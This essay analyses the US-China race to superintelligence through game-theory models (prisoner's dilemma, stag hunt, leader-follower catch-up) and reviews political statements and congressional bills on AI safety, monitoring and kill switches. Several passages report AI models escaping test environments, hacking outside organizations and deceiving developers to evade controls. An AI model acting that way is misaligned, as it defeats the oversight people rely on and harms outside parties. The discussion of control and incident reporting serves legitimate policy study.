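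Katzke and Futerman argue that verification could be far from perfect, because joint restraint is so much better than a race. In another, less encouraging example, the United States is on the verge of building superintelligence, with a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. If the United States stops, there is a 20 percent chance that China will go ahead, which would end in either loss of control or Chinese military dominance. They count these outcomes as equally bad, so a United States that cared only about its survival would take the 10 percent risk. It would prefer to stop only if it were more than 90 percent sure that China would not go ahead.

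The payoffs in the LessWrong post also produce some high thresholds. If Doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the trust needed depends on how likely the winner is to lose control:

| Chance that the winner loses control | Game | Trust needed for restraint |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Prisoner's dilemma | No amount is enough |
| 10% | On the boundary | Complete certainty |
| 12% | Stag hunt | 81% |
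| 15% | Stag hunt | 63% |
| 20% | Stag hunt | 44% |
| 30% | Stag hunt | 26% |

Just above the boundary, then, a stag hunt is hardly easier to manage than a prisoner's dilemma. A state does not want to cheat, but it needs to be almost certain that its rival will not cheat either. The post puts this boundary where an agreement becomes possible in theory, and a cautious government would want to be well past that point.

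Governments may also disagree about the danger. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the same risks and rewards, but acknowledge that real governments may not. Suppose the United States is in the stag hunt with the 62.5 percent threshold but thinks there is a 40 percent chance that China considers AI fairly safe and will race whatever happens. The probability that China holds back is then at most 60 percent, so the United States should race, even if China actually fears loss of control just as much. If that chance is 30 percent, the United States can hold back only if it is at least 89 percent sure that China, if it wanted joint restraint, would trust the United States enough to hold back too. China has to make the same calculation about the United States.

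One state's actions can also confirm the other's fears. *Against racing to AGI* points out that a state that races may convince its rival that it must race too, or that joint restraint is impossible. It concluded in 2025 that the United States and China were not yet in a true race to AGI, and that talk of an inevitable race could start one. A government that accelerates as a precaution may therefore make its rival less likely to hold back, and later cite the rival's response as proof that it was right.

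### If losing to a rival is worse

The usual reply to the stag hunt argument is that defeat by a rival would be worse than a modest risk of losing control. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in the LessWrong post, argued in 2024 that a side months behind on AGI could be left behind permanently. He thought this would make any arms control arrangement extremely unstable, because each side would have a strong incentive to break out and would fear that the other might.

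*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* answers that the harm of losing has no effect on which game the states are playing, because the two games differ only in whether a state does better by racing against a rival that holds back, and it cannot lose to such a rival. This is correct, but the harm of losing does affect how sure a state must be that its rival will hold back before it does the same. Suppose again that Doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and that the winner has a 20 percent chance of losing control. If losing is only as bad as winning is good, a state needs to be 44 percent sure. If losing is as bad as Doom, it needs to be 80 percent sure, and if losing is twice as bad as Doom, 88 percent.

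Aschenbrenner's fear therefore makes an agreement harder to reach, though not impossible. It corresponds to high enmity in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, which excludes teams that would rather see a disaster than a rival's success. Whether a government should prefer a disaster to a rival's success is partly a moral question. Many people would regard human extinction as far worse than domination by a foreign power, but someone who expected a foreign dictatorship to last forever might disagree.

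The post also quotes a different objection from Hunter Ash. A country can hold nuclear weapons in reserve for retaliation, but he thinks it can't do this with AGI, because building it and using it are the same act. A country that kept its promise not to build AGI would therefore have nothing to retaliate with if its rival secretly built a controllable one. He concludes that deterrence fails unless the chance of disaster is well above 50 percent.

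As the post shows, that figure is right only if disaster is no worse than winning is good. Ash's point about retaliation is stronger, but it applies mainly to a prisoner's dilemma. In a stag hunt, a state's fear of losing control deters it from racing, though it still has to trust its rival not to race, without being able to punish it.

Some people disagree that joint restraint would be better than joint racing. Sarah Kreps argues in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that faster AGI development could make relations between the great powers more stable. A government that came to prefer joint racing for this reason would be in a deadlock, and neither trust nor enforcement would help. The LessWrong post also treats deadlock as possible if the chance of losing control is very low and the benefit of winning exceeds the harm of losing.

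### Would a stag hunt need enforcement?

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* argues that if the race is a stag hunt, a treaty does not strictly need enforcement once each side is sure the other will comply. Katzke and Futerman also expect little need for enforcement. They think the prospect of conflict might be enough on its own if political leaders understood the dangers of a race.

*Against racing to AGI* also concludes that the race is a stag hunt, but it does not rely on good incentives alone. It argues that if AGI could give one side a decisive advantage, enforcement would have to be very strong, and even small violations might need a response. It finds few concrete proposals for such enforcement beyond severe economic sanctions.

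Small violations matter because a state can cheat without joining an all-out race. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose their level of safety on a sliding scale. When both teams are completely safe, a team that cuts its precautions slightly gains about twice as much from its better chance of winning as it loses from the added risk. A government might fear an all-out race and still let its laboratories train a model slightly larger than the treaty allows. If both governments keep doing this, they can drift into the race neither wanted. Choosing how strictly to comply is therefore a prisoner's dilemma, even if the choice between a full race and full restraint is a stag hunt.

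Enforcement can also make up for missing trust. The penalty of 4 for racing alone turned the prisoner's dilemma in the sorting test into a stag hunt. In the stag hunt example, the same penalty would lower the trust threshold from 62.5 percent to about 42 percent. It would not change the choice of a state that has already decided to comply, but it would make that state's rival more willing to trust it. A government that does not know which of the two games its rival is playing therefore has reason to want the penalty.

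## What decides which game the race is

The race to superintelligence can be a prisoner's dilemma, a stag hunt or a harmony, depending largely on how much a government wants to win and how bad it thinks a loss of control would be. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, May 2026) models where one game turns into the next. It concludes that self-interest can favour a pause if the possible disaster is bad enough. This was a response to critics who say that pausing is always against a state's interest, even if every state would be better off with a joint pause.

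### The model

Two states each choose once between racing and pausing. Five quantities determine what they should do:

- The capability gap, Δ, is the front-runner's lead in computing power, research and economic size. It is 0 if the two are equal.
- The winner's advantage, *W*, runs from 0 to 1. Winning safely is worth 1 to a state, and losing to a rival that keeps control of its AI is worth 1 − *W*.
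- The cost of losing control, *C*, falls on both states, whoever built the system. If *C* is 2, a disaster is twice as far below zero as a safe win is above it.
- The uncertainty, σ, measures how loosely capability determines the winner. When it is close to zero, even a tiny lead guarantees victory.
- The safety level, *s*, is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for a state that races. A winner that raced therefore has a 15 percent chance of losing control.

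Unlike in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a disaster can be much worse than total defeat, which makes a stag hunt possible.

A state's expected payoff, where *t* is its rival's safety level, is:

(chance of winning) × [*s* − (1 − *s*)*C*] + (chance of losing) × [*t*(1 − *W*) − (1 − *t*)*C*]

Each bracket combines a safe outcome with a disaster, weighted by how careful the winner was. The loser's precautions don't affect the danger, because only the winner's system matters.

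Racing makes a state faster but less safe. A state that races while its rival pauses multiplies its odds of winning by *m* = e^(0.15/σ). When σ is 0.1, *m* is about 4.5, so one of two equal rivals can raise its chance of winning from 50 to 82 percent by racing while the other pauses.

Setting the payoffs from pausing and racing equal gives two thresholds for *C*. If *q* is the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice, a state does better to pause when:

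| Rival's choice | The state should pause if *C* is greater than |
|---|---|
| Pause | *qW*(1 − 1/*m*) ÷ 0.15 − 1 |
| Race | 0.85*qW*(*m* − 1) ÷ 0.15 − 1 |

### Equal rivals

Suppose the two states are equally capable, the winner takes everything (*W* = 1) and σ is 0.1. The first threshold is then about 1.59 and the second about 8.86. Below 1.59, each state races whatever the other does. Between the two thresholds, each wants to do what the other does, so the game is a stag hunt. Above 8.86, each pauses even if the other races.

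The same formulas give the payoffs for particular values of *C*, and how sure a state must be that its rival will pause before it should pause too:

| *C* | Both pause | Pause alone | Race alone | Both race | Game | Trust needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.57 | 0.28 | Prisoner's dilemma | No amount is enough |
| 2 | 0.50 | −0.06 | 0.45 | 0.13 | Stag hunt | 79% |
| 4 | 0.50 | −0.31 | 0.20 | −0.18 | Stag hunt | 31% |
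| 8 | 0.50 | −0.80 | −0.29 | −0.78 | Stag hunt | 3% |
| 10 | 0.50 | −1.04 | −0.53 | −1.08 | Harmony | None |

The technology is the same in every row. The race moves through all three games as the two governments come to believe a disaster would be worse.

The second threshold is much higher than the first because a state that pauses alone reduces the danger very little. If both race, the chance of disaster is 15 percent. If one pauses, the other wins 82 percent of the time, so the chance falls only to about 12 percent. The state that pauses gives up 32 percentage points of its chance of winning to remove less than 3 points of danger. If its rival is already pausing, the same sacrifice removes the remaining 12 points. In the sorting test's terms, *h* is small and most of the safety benefit is in *j*.

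A smaller prize makes restraint easier. If *W* is 0.7, the thresholds fall to about 0.81 and 5.91, so two governments that put *C* at 1 move from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt, and two that put it at 7 move from a stag hunt to a harmony. If *W* is below about 0.39, there is no prisoner's dilemma, even when *C* is zero. Sharing the benefits would therefore help, as in the model by Abraham and colleagues, even if nobody came to think AI more dangerous.

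Uncertainty has a similar effect. Doubling σ to 0.2 lowers the thresholds to about 0.76 and 2.16, because cutting corners then does less to improve a state's chance of winning. One of the two states always wins in the formula, so σ works more like luck than like doubt about whether superintelligence is possible, which is how Roussel and colleagues interpret it. A government with that doubt would expect less benefit from winning and less danger from racing, and the model does not compare those two effects.

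"Pausing" here means a temporary halt to make development as safe as possible, after which one of the states still wins. Two states that pause have the same chances of winning as two that race, without the danger, so both always prefer a joint pause to a joint race. These assumptions rule out a deadlock. A government that badly wanted the benefits of superintelligence soon, or that was considering a permanent ban, would have different payoffs.

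### When one country is ahead

A lead gives the two countries different thresholds. The front-runner is likely to win anyway, so it gains less by cutting corners. The follower is likely to lose unless it takes risks. With *W* at 1 and σ at 0.1, the stable outcomes are:

| Gap | Front-runner's chance of winning | Both race | In between | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | *C* below 1.59 | Stag hunt, 1.59 to 8.86 | Above 8.86 |
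| 0.1 | 73% | Below 2.79 | Stag hunt, 2.79 to 4.31 | Above 4.31 |
| 0.2 | 88% | Below 1.35 | Front-runner pauses and follower races, 1.35 to 3.56 | Above 3.56 |

The chances of winning in the table assume that both countries make the same choice. In the last row, if the follower is racing, the front-runner can pause, cutting the chance of disaster from 15 to about 6 percent, and still win 62 percent of the time. The follower raises its chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent by racing while the front-runner pauses. Roussel and colleagues call this pattern "subversion". With these values of *W* and σ, it appears once the front-runner's chance of winning exceeds about 79 percent.

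An agreement simply to pause would not appeal to such a follower. If *C* is 2, racing against a paused front-runner is worth 0.21 to the follower, while a joint pause is worth only 0.12. But the front-runner would get 0.88 from a joint pause instead of 0.51, so it could give the follower a share of the benefits and still gain. It could also threaten to race if the follower did, which would leave the follower with −0.20. The follower might not believe this threat, because carrying it out would lower the front-runner's payoff to 0.45.

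A lead can also make trust unnecessary at a lower *C*. When *C* is above 3.56, the front-runner pauses whatever the follower does. The follower knows this and does better to pause too, although it would race if the front-runner did. Two equal rivals need a *C* of 8.86 before they can pause without trusting each other.

Roussel and colleagues' formulas only partly support their claim that the temptation to race is strongest when the countries are neck and neck. Joint racing remains possible at higher values of *C* when the countries are equal than when one leads, because each may race out of fear of the other. But racing is the only stable outcome over a wider range of *C* when the gap is moderate, up to about 3.1, because a follower that is some way behind has more to gain from taking risks than an equal does. So a narrowing lead can make a joint pause possible, while making it depend more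 on trust.

### What the model leaves out

In the model, each country moves once, so neither can watch the other and respond. Roussel and colleagues expect that in a longer game a state would pause for as long as extra safety was worth more than getting ahead of its rival, and then race. A joint pause could therefore break down near the end, much as in Abraham and colleagues' repeated game. The model's race also ends when one state succeeds, although in reality the loser might carry on and lose control of its own system.

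The game has only two players. More would probably make pausing harder, as in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, where danger rose with the number of teams. Real governments also don't act as single players. An American president has to think about elections, and a policy that serves the country over twenty years may lose a party the next one.

The fixed 15 percent risk matters a great deal. Roussel and colleagues chose it after looking at surveys of AI researchers, in which between 38 and 51 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of a disaster on this scale. Median forecasts of human extinction are often nearer 5 percent. Such figures show widespread concern, but they do not single out 15 percent. If the advantage in speed stays the same and only the danger changes, two equal rivals with *W* at 1 and σ at 0.1 face these thresholds:

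| Chance that a racing winner loses control | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.8 | 32 |
| 15% | 1.59 | 8.86 |
| 30% | 0.29 | 3.1 |

A government that considers disaster terrible but unlikely may therefore race. The published model ties risk to speed, so a state that accepts a 30 percent risk also goes faster. The first threshold is then 0.58, but the second rises to about 21, because a state that pauses alone would almost certainly lose.

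Both states also share the same *C*, and each knows it. If they disagreed about *C* instead, the less worried state could decide the outcome. Suppose one of two equal rivals puts *C* at 1 and the other puts it at 4. The first races whatever the second does. The second would pause if the first did, but it races too because 4 is well below 8.86. If the second put *C* at 10, it would pause and let the first race. Persuading only one government that superintelligence is dangerous may therefore achieve nothing or give the other government the lead.

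### Is concern rising?

Roussel and colleagues recognize that governments act on what they believe about *C*, and they argue that the perceived cost is rising. A 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause drew more than 30,000 signatures. In a poll that year, 61 percent of Americans said AI posed a risk to humanity. President Biden signed an executive order on AI safety in October 2023, and 28 countries signed a declaration on catastrophic risks at the Bletchley Park summit the next month.

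This is good evidence about researchers and the public, but weaker evidence about the people who would decide on a pause. Some of the political evidence has since been reversed. President Trump revoked Biden's order in 2025 and did not issue a fuller order of his own until June 2026, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026).

Believing that AI is more powerful can also make matters worse, because it may raise *W* along with *C*. Suppose two equal rivals see AI as a useful industry and put *W* at 0.4 and *C* at 0.5, which makes the race a stag hunt. If they come to believe in superintelligence and raise *W* to 1 and *C* to 1.2, the race becomes a prisoner's dilemma, even though they now fear a disaster more than twice as much. But *W* cannot go above 1 and *C* has no upper limit, so fear could eventually outweigh ambition.

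### What Washington believes

Trump's statements in September 2026 suggest a high *W* and a low estimate of the danger. On 13 September a reporter asked him whether the AI industry should slow down. He described a winner-takes-all contest, replying that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins" (*US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait*, 2026). The next day he called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX" and said that China was the only one happy about efforts to limit the technology.

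The remark about China compares racing with holding back unilaterally, so it does not show what Trump would do if China paused. His wish to keep the lead is more informative because it suggests an offensive motive that assurances from Beijing would not remove.

Trump's tone softened later in the autumn. In early November he said he did not mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails*, 2026). On 19 November he still rejected global regulation of AI (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). A day later he spoke of "joint guardrails" with China. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a LessWrong post, also quotes his remark that superintelligence "may be too super".

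He may have come to take the danger more seriously. But conditional support for guardrails fits a prisoner's dilemma as well as a stag hunt.

Other powerful Americans disagree. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called in September for slower development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed him. Altman said that competitive pressure did not justify recklessness and that companies would need the government's help with international coordination, which suggests he thinks the gain from restraint depends on what others do. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, said the risks were overblown, and Trump phoned him during a podcast to agree that there was too much alarm. These executives can influence the president's estimate of *C*, but they also have money at stake. A slower race would need fewer of Nvidia's chips, while rules that slowed everyone might protect the companies already in front.

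### What Beijing believes

The strongest Chinese statement came from *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. In *How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance*, Qing Yuan (青原, 2026) wrote on 16 November that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. The essay says that during an "intelligence explosion", AI might develop goals that differ from what humans expect and even threaten human survival. It adds that no single country can manage such risks.

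Matt Sheehan, whom jacquesthibs cites, considers this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The language implies a very high *C* and a belief that safety depends on what other countries do. But one warning in a list of AI's problems is not a change of policy, and some readers may take it as the journal's own view.

The *Qiushi* essay's remedies are also much milder than its warning. It calls for keeping AI under human control but not for slower development, and it supports leaving industry room to experiment. It proposes that countries begin with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings and disaster relief, and build trust from there. It blames unnamed countries' export controls for destroying the trust that cooperation on military AI and joint risk assessment would need.

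An earlier article on the journal's website took the same position. In July, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Zhong Yan (钟言, 2026) responded in *Who Will Take the Blame if AI Gets out of Control?* that loss of control was increasingly recognized as a real risk, and cited Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance. The model's 15 percent is the midpoint of that range. Yet the article insisted that the answer was to speed up governance, and "absolutely not" to refuse to develop AI. It attributed the incident to America's market-led approach.

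A government can hold both views without contradicting itself. China is behind, and in the model a follower needs a higher *C* than its rival before it prefers a joint pause. With a gap of 0.2, China would still race against a paused United States if it put *C* at 3, meaning that it feared a disaster three times as much as it valued a safe win. Or Chinese officials may think that better governance can remove most of the danger, and so see no need to choose between safety and speed.

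Chinese officials also worry about losing political control. In September the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, warned that AI could endanger the Communist Party's hold on power (The News International, *China’s spy chief reveals growing fears over AI’s impact on communist party*, 2026). The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) contrasts the American fear of rogue AI with Beijing's more immediate fear that people will use AI to tear society apart. Puel's *La grande peur de Xi face à l’IA* (2026) likewise treats China's AI race as inseparable from the Party's need to stay in control. This fear gives Beijing a strong reason to regulate AI at home but a much weaker reason to support a joint pause, because an American pause would not protect the Party from Chinese users of Chinese models.

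But the two fears can coexist. Thorbecke (2026) reports in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* that Beijing's new AI safety framework warns that AI may show a self-accelerating trend. Amodei's worry about AI building the next generation of AI therefore appears in Chinese policy documents too.

### Does China see a decisive prize?

Zhou Li (周力, 2026), in *From Technological Change to Global Governance*, writes that every major country sees AI as a key field for seizing the commanding heights of future development. That is a reason to compete hard, but it does not imply that the winner takes everything. Countries also compete to lead industries such as cars and aircraft, and those that come second still make sales. A *W* of 1 requires the further belief that the winner can dominate everyone else permanently.

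jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese AI companies have begun to believe in AGI but not in superintelligence. If so, their *W* may be well below 1, but so may their *C*, since a system no cleverer than people is easier to contain. The gap between the two beliefs may be closing. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves its own abilities, "a very plain idea".

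Some Chinese researchers already fear a permanent winner. In a widely shared post, partly translated in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang 2026), Liu Shengyu of DeepSeek wrote that he had "no choice" but to join a "cruel arms race", because other companies would build the same models if he held back. Liu was writing about the loss of his own profession, not human extinction, but he reasons like a player who removes no danger by stopping alone. He especially did not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI, which is a reason for a high *W* in the model. One engineer's post is little evidence of what the Politburo thinks, but it does show that an American company's warnings about AI can sound in China like an attempt to own the technology.

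### Words and actions

Public statements are poor evidence of what governments believe, because governments can gain by misrepresenting their beliefs. A follower benefits if its warnings persuade the front-runner to slow down. A front-runner that wants concessions may play down its fear. In September, Trump said he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). Yet *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported the same day that the two governments had just held their first AI dialogue.

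Palmer (2026) argues in *Why Trump and Xi Won't Cooperate on AI Safety* that the two leaders have fundamentally different ideas about AI. If he is right, the model is wrong to assume a shared *C* where it matters most, and the less worried leader could keep both countries racing.

Governments' actions are more revealing, though not conclusive. Neither country has stopped its developers from pursuing more powerful AI, so neither is behaving as if a full pause were a harmony. If the American lead is large, the United States is also not behaving like a front-runner that puts *C* above the level at which it should pause alone. But continued racing is consistent with both a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt, because in both games a state races if its rival does. The difference would show only if one side visibly held back and the other had to decide whether to overtake it.

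## What one state can do alone about loss of control

Even a government that refuses to slow its AI developers can make them less likely to lose control of what they build. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their unreleased models had hacked outside organizations. Both companies paused training on new models, strengthened their safeguards and then largely resumed, according to Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They did not need a promise from a Chinese competitor before taking these steps.

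An AI system that escapes may well do its first damage nearby, on the networks it can reach from its developer's computers. Safeguards against escape therefore have an *h* for the state that requires them, even if its rival takes no care at all. The measures differ mainly in how much ground they give up, which is *a* in the sorting test:

| Measure | What it does | Main cost | Ground lost to a rival |
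|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before a model starts work inside the company | Finds deception or attempts to escape early | Staff, computing power and some delay | Little if the tests take days, a lot if they take months |
| Monitoring internal AI agents | Catches an agent that breaks its limits while people can still stop it | Computing power, and people to read the alerts | Almost none |
| Reporting incidents | Lets other developers fix the same fault | Paperwork and embarrassment | Almost none |
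| A working off switch | Lets people end an incident | Engineering | None until someone uses it |
| Safety research | Makes later models less dangerous | Chips and researchers | None if the chips would have served customers |
| Slowing or pausing | Gives researchers more time with each generation of models | Later products | The whole delay |

Monitoring and reporting are the clearest harmonies, since *a* is close to zero and *h* only has to exceed the direct cost. A developer may still avoid reporting, because the report would embarrass it while its competitors learned from the incident. Only a government can make all developers report. In a 16 September letter to the Senate, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), a coalition complained that companies had not been fully transparent about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models.

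Pausing is the hard step for a state to take alone. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 8 September: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." His reasoning fits a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, but it assumes that the United States would lose too much by pausing alone. That loss would depend on how fast China could catch up.

### A leader and a follower

The economist Li Gan modelled this in *Agreements Have a Clock*. A leading country and a follower each go through a "takeoff", which starts with AI that can automate the engineering of AI models and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each country divides its computing power among serving customers, making models more capable, and researching safety. At full speed, the leader puts 50 percent into capability and 5 percent into safety, and finishes in 18 months. Better models speed up research,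 so the first half of the capability scale takes about 15 months and the second half about three.

The danger of a catastrophe in any month has two sources. One is having a model of a given capability in use, and the other is training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. Safety knowledge reduces both:

danger per month = (danger of the current model + danger of each step up × speed of progress) × e^(−safety knowledge)

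A year of safety research at the normal rate cuts the danger at every later level by about 64%. A slower country therefore reaches each level knowing more about safety, but it also spends more months exposed to the danger at that level. Delay makes the country safer only if the first effect is larger.

The follower advances in two ways:

follower's progress per month = its own research + 10.6 percent of its gap with the leader

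The second term is diffusion, the spread of the leader's methods to the follower. At the start, the follower is six months behind and gets 81 percent of its progress from diffusion. If the leader halts, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, because it has less to copy as the gap narrows.

A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose the follower initially closes one-sixth of the gap a month, four-fifths of that by copying, and its own research never speeds up. After six months, 31 percent of the gap is left, and closing the rest takes another six. Its own research alone would have taken 30 months to close the whole gap.

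On the same assumptions, if the leader stops for two weeks to repair a fault, the follower closes only about 7 percent of the gap, which widens again once the leader resumes its old speed. A state can therefore make a company stop and fix a dangerous model without losing much of its lead, even if it has no deal with its rival.

A leader can also slow down a great deal without losing its lead. It has to move only as fast as the follower's own research, which in Gan's scenario runs at about 13 percent of the leader's full pace at the same capability and date. Since research speed rises with the square root of computing power, the leader needs to devote only about 0.86 percent of its computing power to capability. But it would have almost no margin, and would lose the lead if it even slightly underestimated the follower's speed.

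The six-month lag, the 12-month catch-up time and the 18-month takeoff are assumptions from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, not measurements of the United States and China. Gan chose the rate of diffusion to fit them. The model therefore shows how much China must be copying if the 12-month estimate is right, but does not predict that China would need 12 months. With the constant-speed formula, the share of the follower's progress that comes from diffusion would be 94 percent for a four-month lag and 58 percent for an eight-month lag. A follower that was six months behind and copied nothing would catch up in six months.

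### Safer at home, more dangerous worldwide

The same model compares policies the leader could adopt while the follower races. If the leader races too, the chance of a global catastrophe in the model is 80 percent.

| Leader's policy | Global risk if the first to finish ends the danger | Global risk if the follower's danger continues | Shortest catch-up time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race at full speed | 80% | 99% | 9.9 months |
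| Raise safety research to 25%, taken from customers | 57% | 99% | 9.9 months |
| Cut capability research to 5% and raise safety to 25% | 41% | 86% | 4.5 months |
| Pause for 12 months and move the research computing power to safety | 29% | 94% | 0 |
| Pause for 12 months and give all computing power to customers | 71% | 96% | 0 |
| Cap the danger in any month | 97% | 99% | 1.5 months |
| Do research only with older models | 87% | 97% | 3.9 months |

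The cap on monthly danger makes the leader slow down whenever its development would be too risky. It cuts the leader's own risk, calculated without the follower, from 75 to 65 percent, but raises the global risk from 80 to 97 percent. Making the leader do its research with models from some months earlier has a similar effect, cutting its own risk to 68 percent and raising the global risk to 87 percent.

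Both rules slow the leader mainly near the end, when models are most capable and most dangerous. The follower, which learns about safety half as fast, keeps going and almost catches up at that point. In a full-speed race, 13 percentage points of the global risk come from the follower's laboratories. The cap raises that to 47 points, and the rule on older models raises it to 36.

The result also depends on whether the danger ends everywhere once the first country completes the takeoff. Gan's main case assumes that it does, perhaps because that country uses its AI to stop the other's, so slowing the leader prolongs the danger from the follower. If the follower's danger instead continues until it finishes too, the global risk is 99 percent with or without the cap, and 97 percent with the rule on older models. A government that doubts it could protect itself from a Chinese accident after finishing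 first has less reason to fear that these rules would backfire, but also less reason to expect much from acting alone.

Under the main assumption, extra safety research looks best because it lowers the risk from 80 to 57 percent without shrinking the lead. But it also cuts customers' share of computing power from 45 to 25 percent, so companies lose revenue and may lose some customers to the rival. Few companies would accept that unless a government required it of all of them.

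A 12-month pause by the leader alone cuts the risk to 29 percent, hardly worse than the 27 percent for a joint pause of the same length. The benefit comes mostly from moving computing power into safety, since a pause that gives it all to customers leaves the risk at 71 percent. Pausing alone looks much worse in Roussel and colleagues' model, because the two rivals start out equal and the one that races usually wins. In Gan's scenario, the leader is ahead, resumes with more computing power and still finishes first.

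For a leader that believes these figures, *h* is large and *j* is small, so even a lone pause might pass the sorting test. But the leader has no margin left by the end of the pause, and it has to rely on an estimate of the catch-up time, which nobody has measured. A government that puts the danger at 5 percent instead of 80 has far less to gain from pausing. Gan analyzes agreements on the assumption that each country would rather race, whatever the other does.

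If the follower stopped completely, it would remove only about 5 percentage points of the global risk, compared with 51 for the leader's pause, because the leader's own 75 percent risk would remain. A Chinese government that greatly feared loss of control could therefore badly want American restraint and still see little reason to hold back itself. For China, most of the benefit is in *e*, which drops out of the test.

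The leader can also gain time by slowing the follower. Halving diffusion, for instance by guarding research secrets better, lengthens the catch-up time from 12 to 14.9 months. If the leader uses the extra time to pause for longer, the global risk falls from 29 to 18 percent. Cutting the speed of the follower's own research by a quarter, as chip restrictions might, gives a catch-up time of 13.5 months and a risk of 24 percent. The model leaves out the downsides of such measures, including the loss of trust that the *Qiushi* essay blamed on export controls.

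### Three proposals in Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three serious proposals for governing the most advanced AI. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compared them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, while leaving stronger state laws in place. They differ in how much they would demand:

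| Proposal | Who checks the models | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as revised | Independent organizations | Evaluation, but no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organizations | Government approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Government safety standards, with tests before internal or public use |

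The FRONTIER Act mostly contains cheap safeguards. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) describes the July version, which applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Developers would have to report any loss of control. They would also have to report any case outside testing in which a model deceived its developer to get around controls in a way that showed a much greater risk of catastrophe. The largest companies would give an independent organization continuous access to their records. If that organization found an imminent danger of catastrophe, it would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary, who could suspend a model's development or internal use. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90 unless the Secretary made a new finding.

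The usefulness of a reporting rule depends on how it defines an incident. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that an earlier federal draft, the Great American AI Act, left out cases in which a model uses deception to evade its developer's controls, although state laws cover them. Such deception can be the first sign that a developer is losing control, before anyone is harmed.

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. Its licences would work well against a model that becomes dangerous once customers use it. But a company can use a model for months before releasing it, and the models behind the July incidents were still unreleased, so a rule that applied only at release would have come too late. After those incidents, Representative Suhas Subramanyam sought to add model-containment language to the FRONTIER Act (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment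 language to FRONTIER Act*).

The SAFE AI Act would do the most about loss of control, because its tests would take place before a company used a model internally. It would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that affect outsiders. Its sponsors' outline also includes incident reporting and emergency powers (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

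The draft would go beyond cheap safeguards by letting CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, make companies set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow. CAISI could also require enough human oversight to rule out fully automated AI research. If it used these powers while China raced, *a* could be large. But the powers are optional, so a president could introduce the tests at once and delay the limits on growth until China accepted similar ones. Without such powers, an American promise to slow down would depend on companies' goodwill.

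Timing is the draft's main weakness. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. In Gan's scenario, that is long enough for the whole takeoff.

Congress could also pass some of the least burdensome measures separately. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran have proposed requiring developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026). The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, summarized by the Office of Rep. Whitesides, would have CAISI track how AI systems research and develop their own successors. Neither bill would noticeably slow American companies.

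Some requirements will take effect without an act of Congress. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's task force on superintelligence, the "SI Force", has given leading developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. An Illinois law will require independent audits from January 2028. Neither requirement depends on China doing the same, as the test predicts for measures with a low *a*.

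### What Beijing requires

In a speech at the launch of the World AI Cooperation Organization, Xi Jinping called for AI to be "secure and controllable" and "always under human control", according to the Center for American Progress. Developers need more specific rules than this principle to know what to test or when to stop.

China's compulsory registration and testing let officials examine a model before the public uses it, and Beijing could add tests for deception or escape. But loss of control can begin before a model is released. China's 2023 Interim Measures on generative AI services exempt companies that develop or use a model without offering it to the public. A rule with that exemption would not cover an incident like the one at OpenAI.

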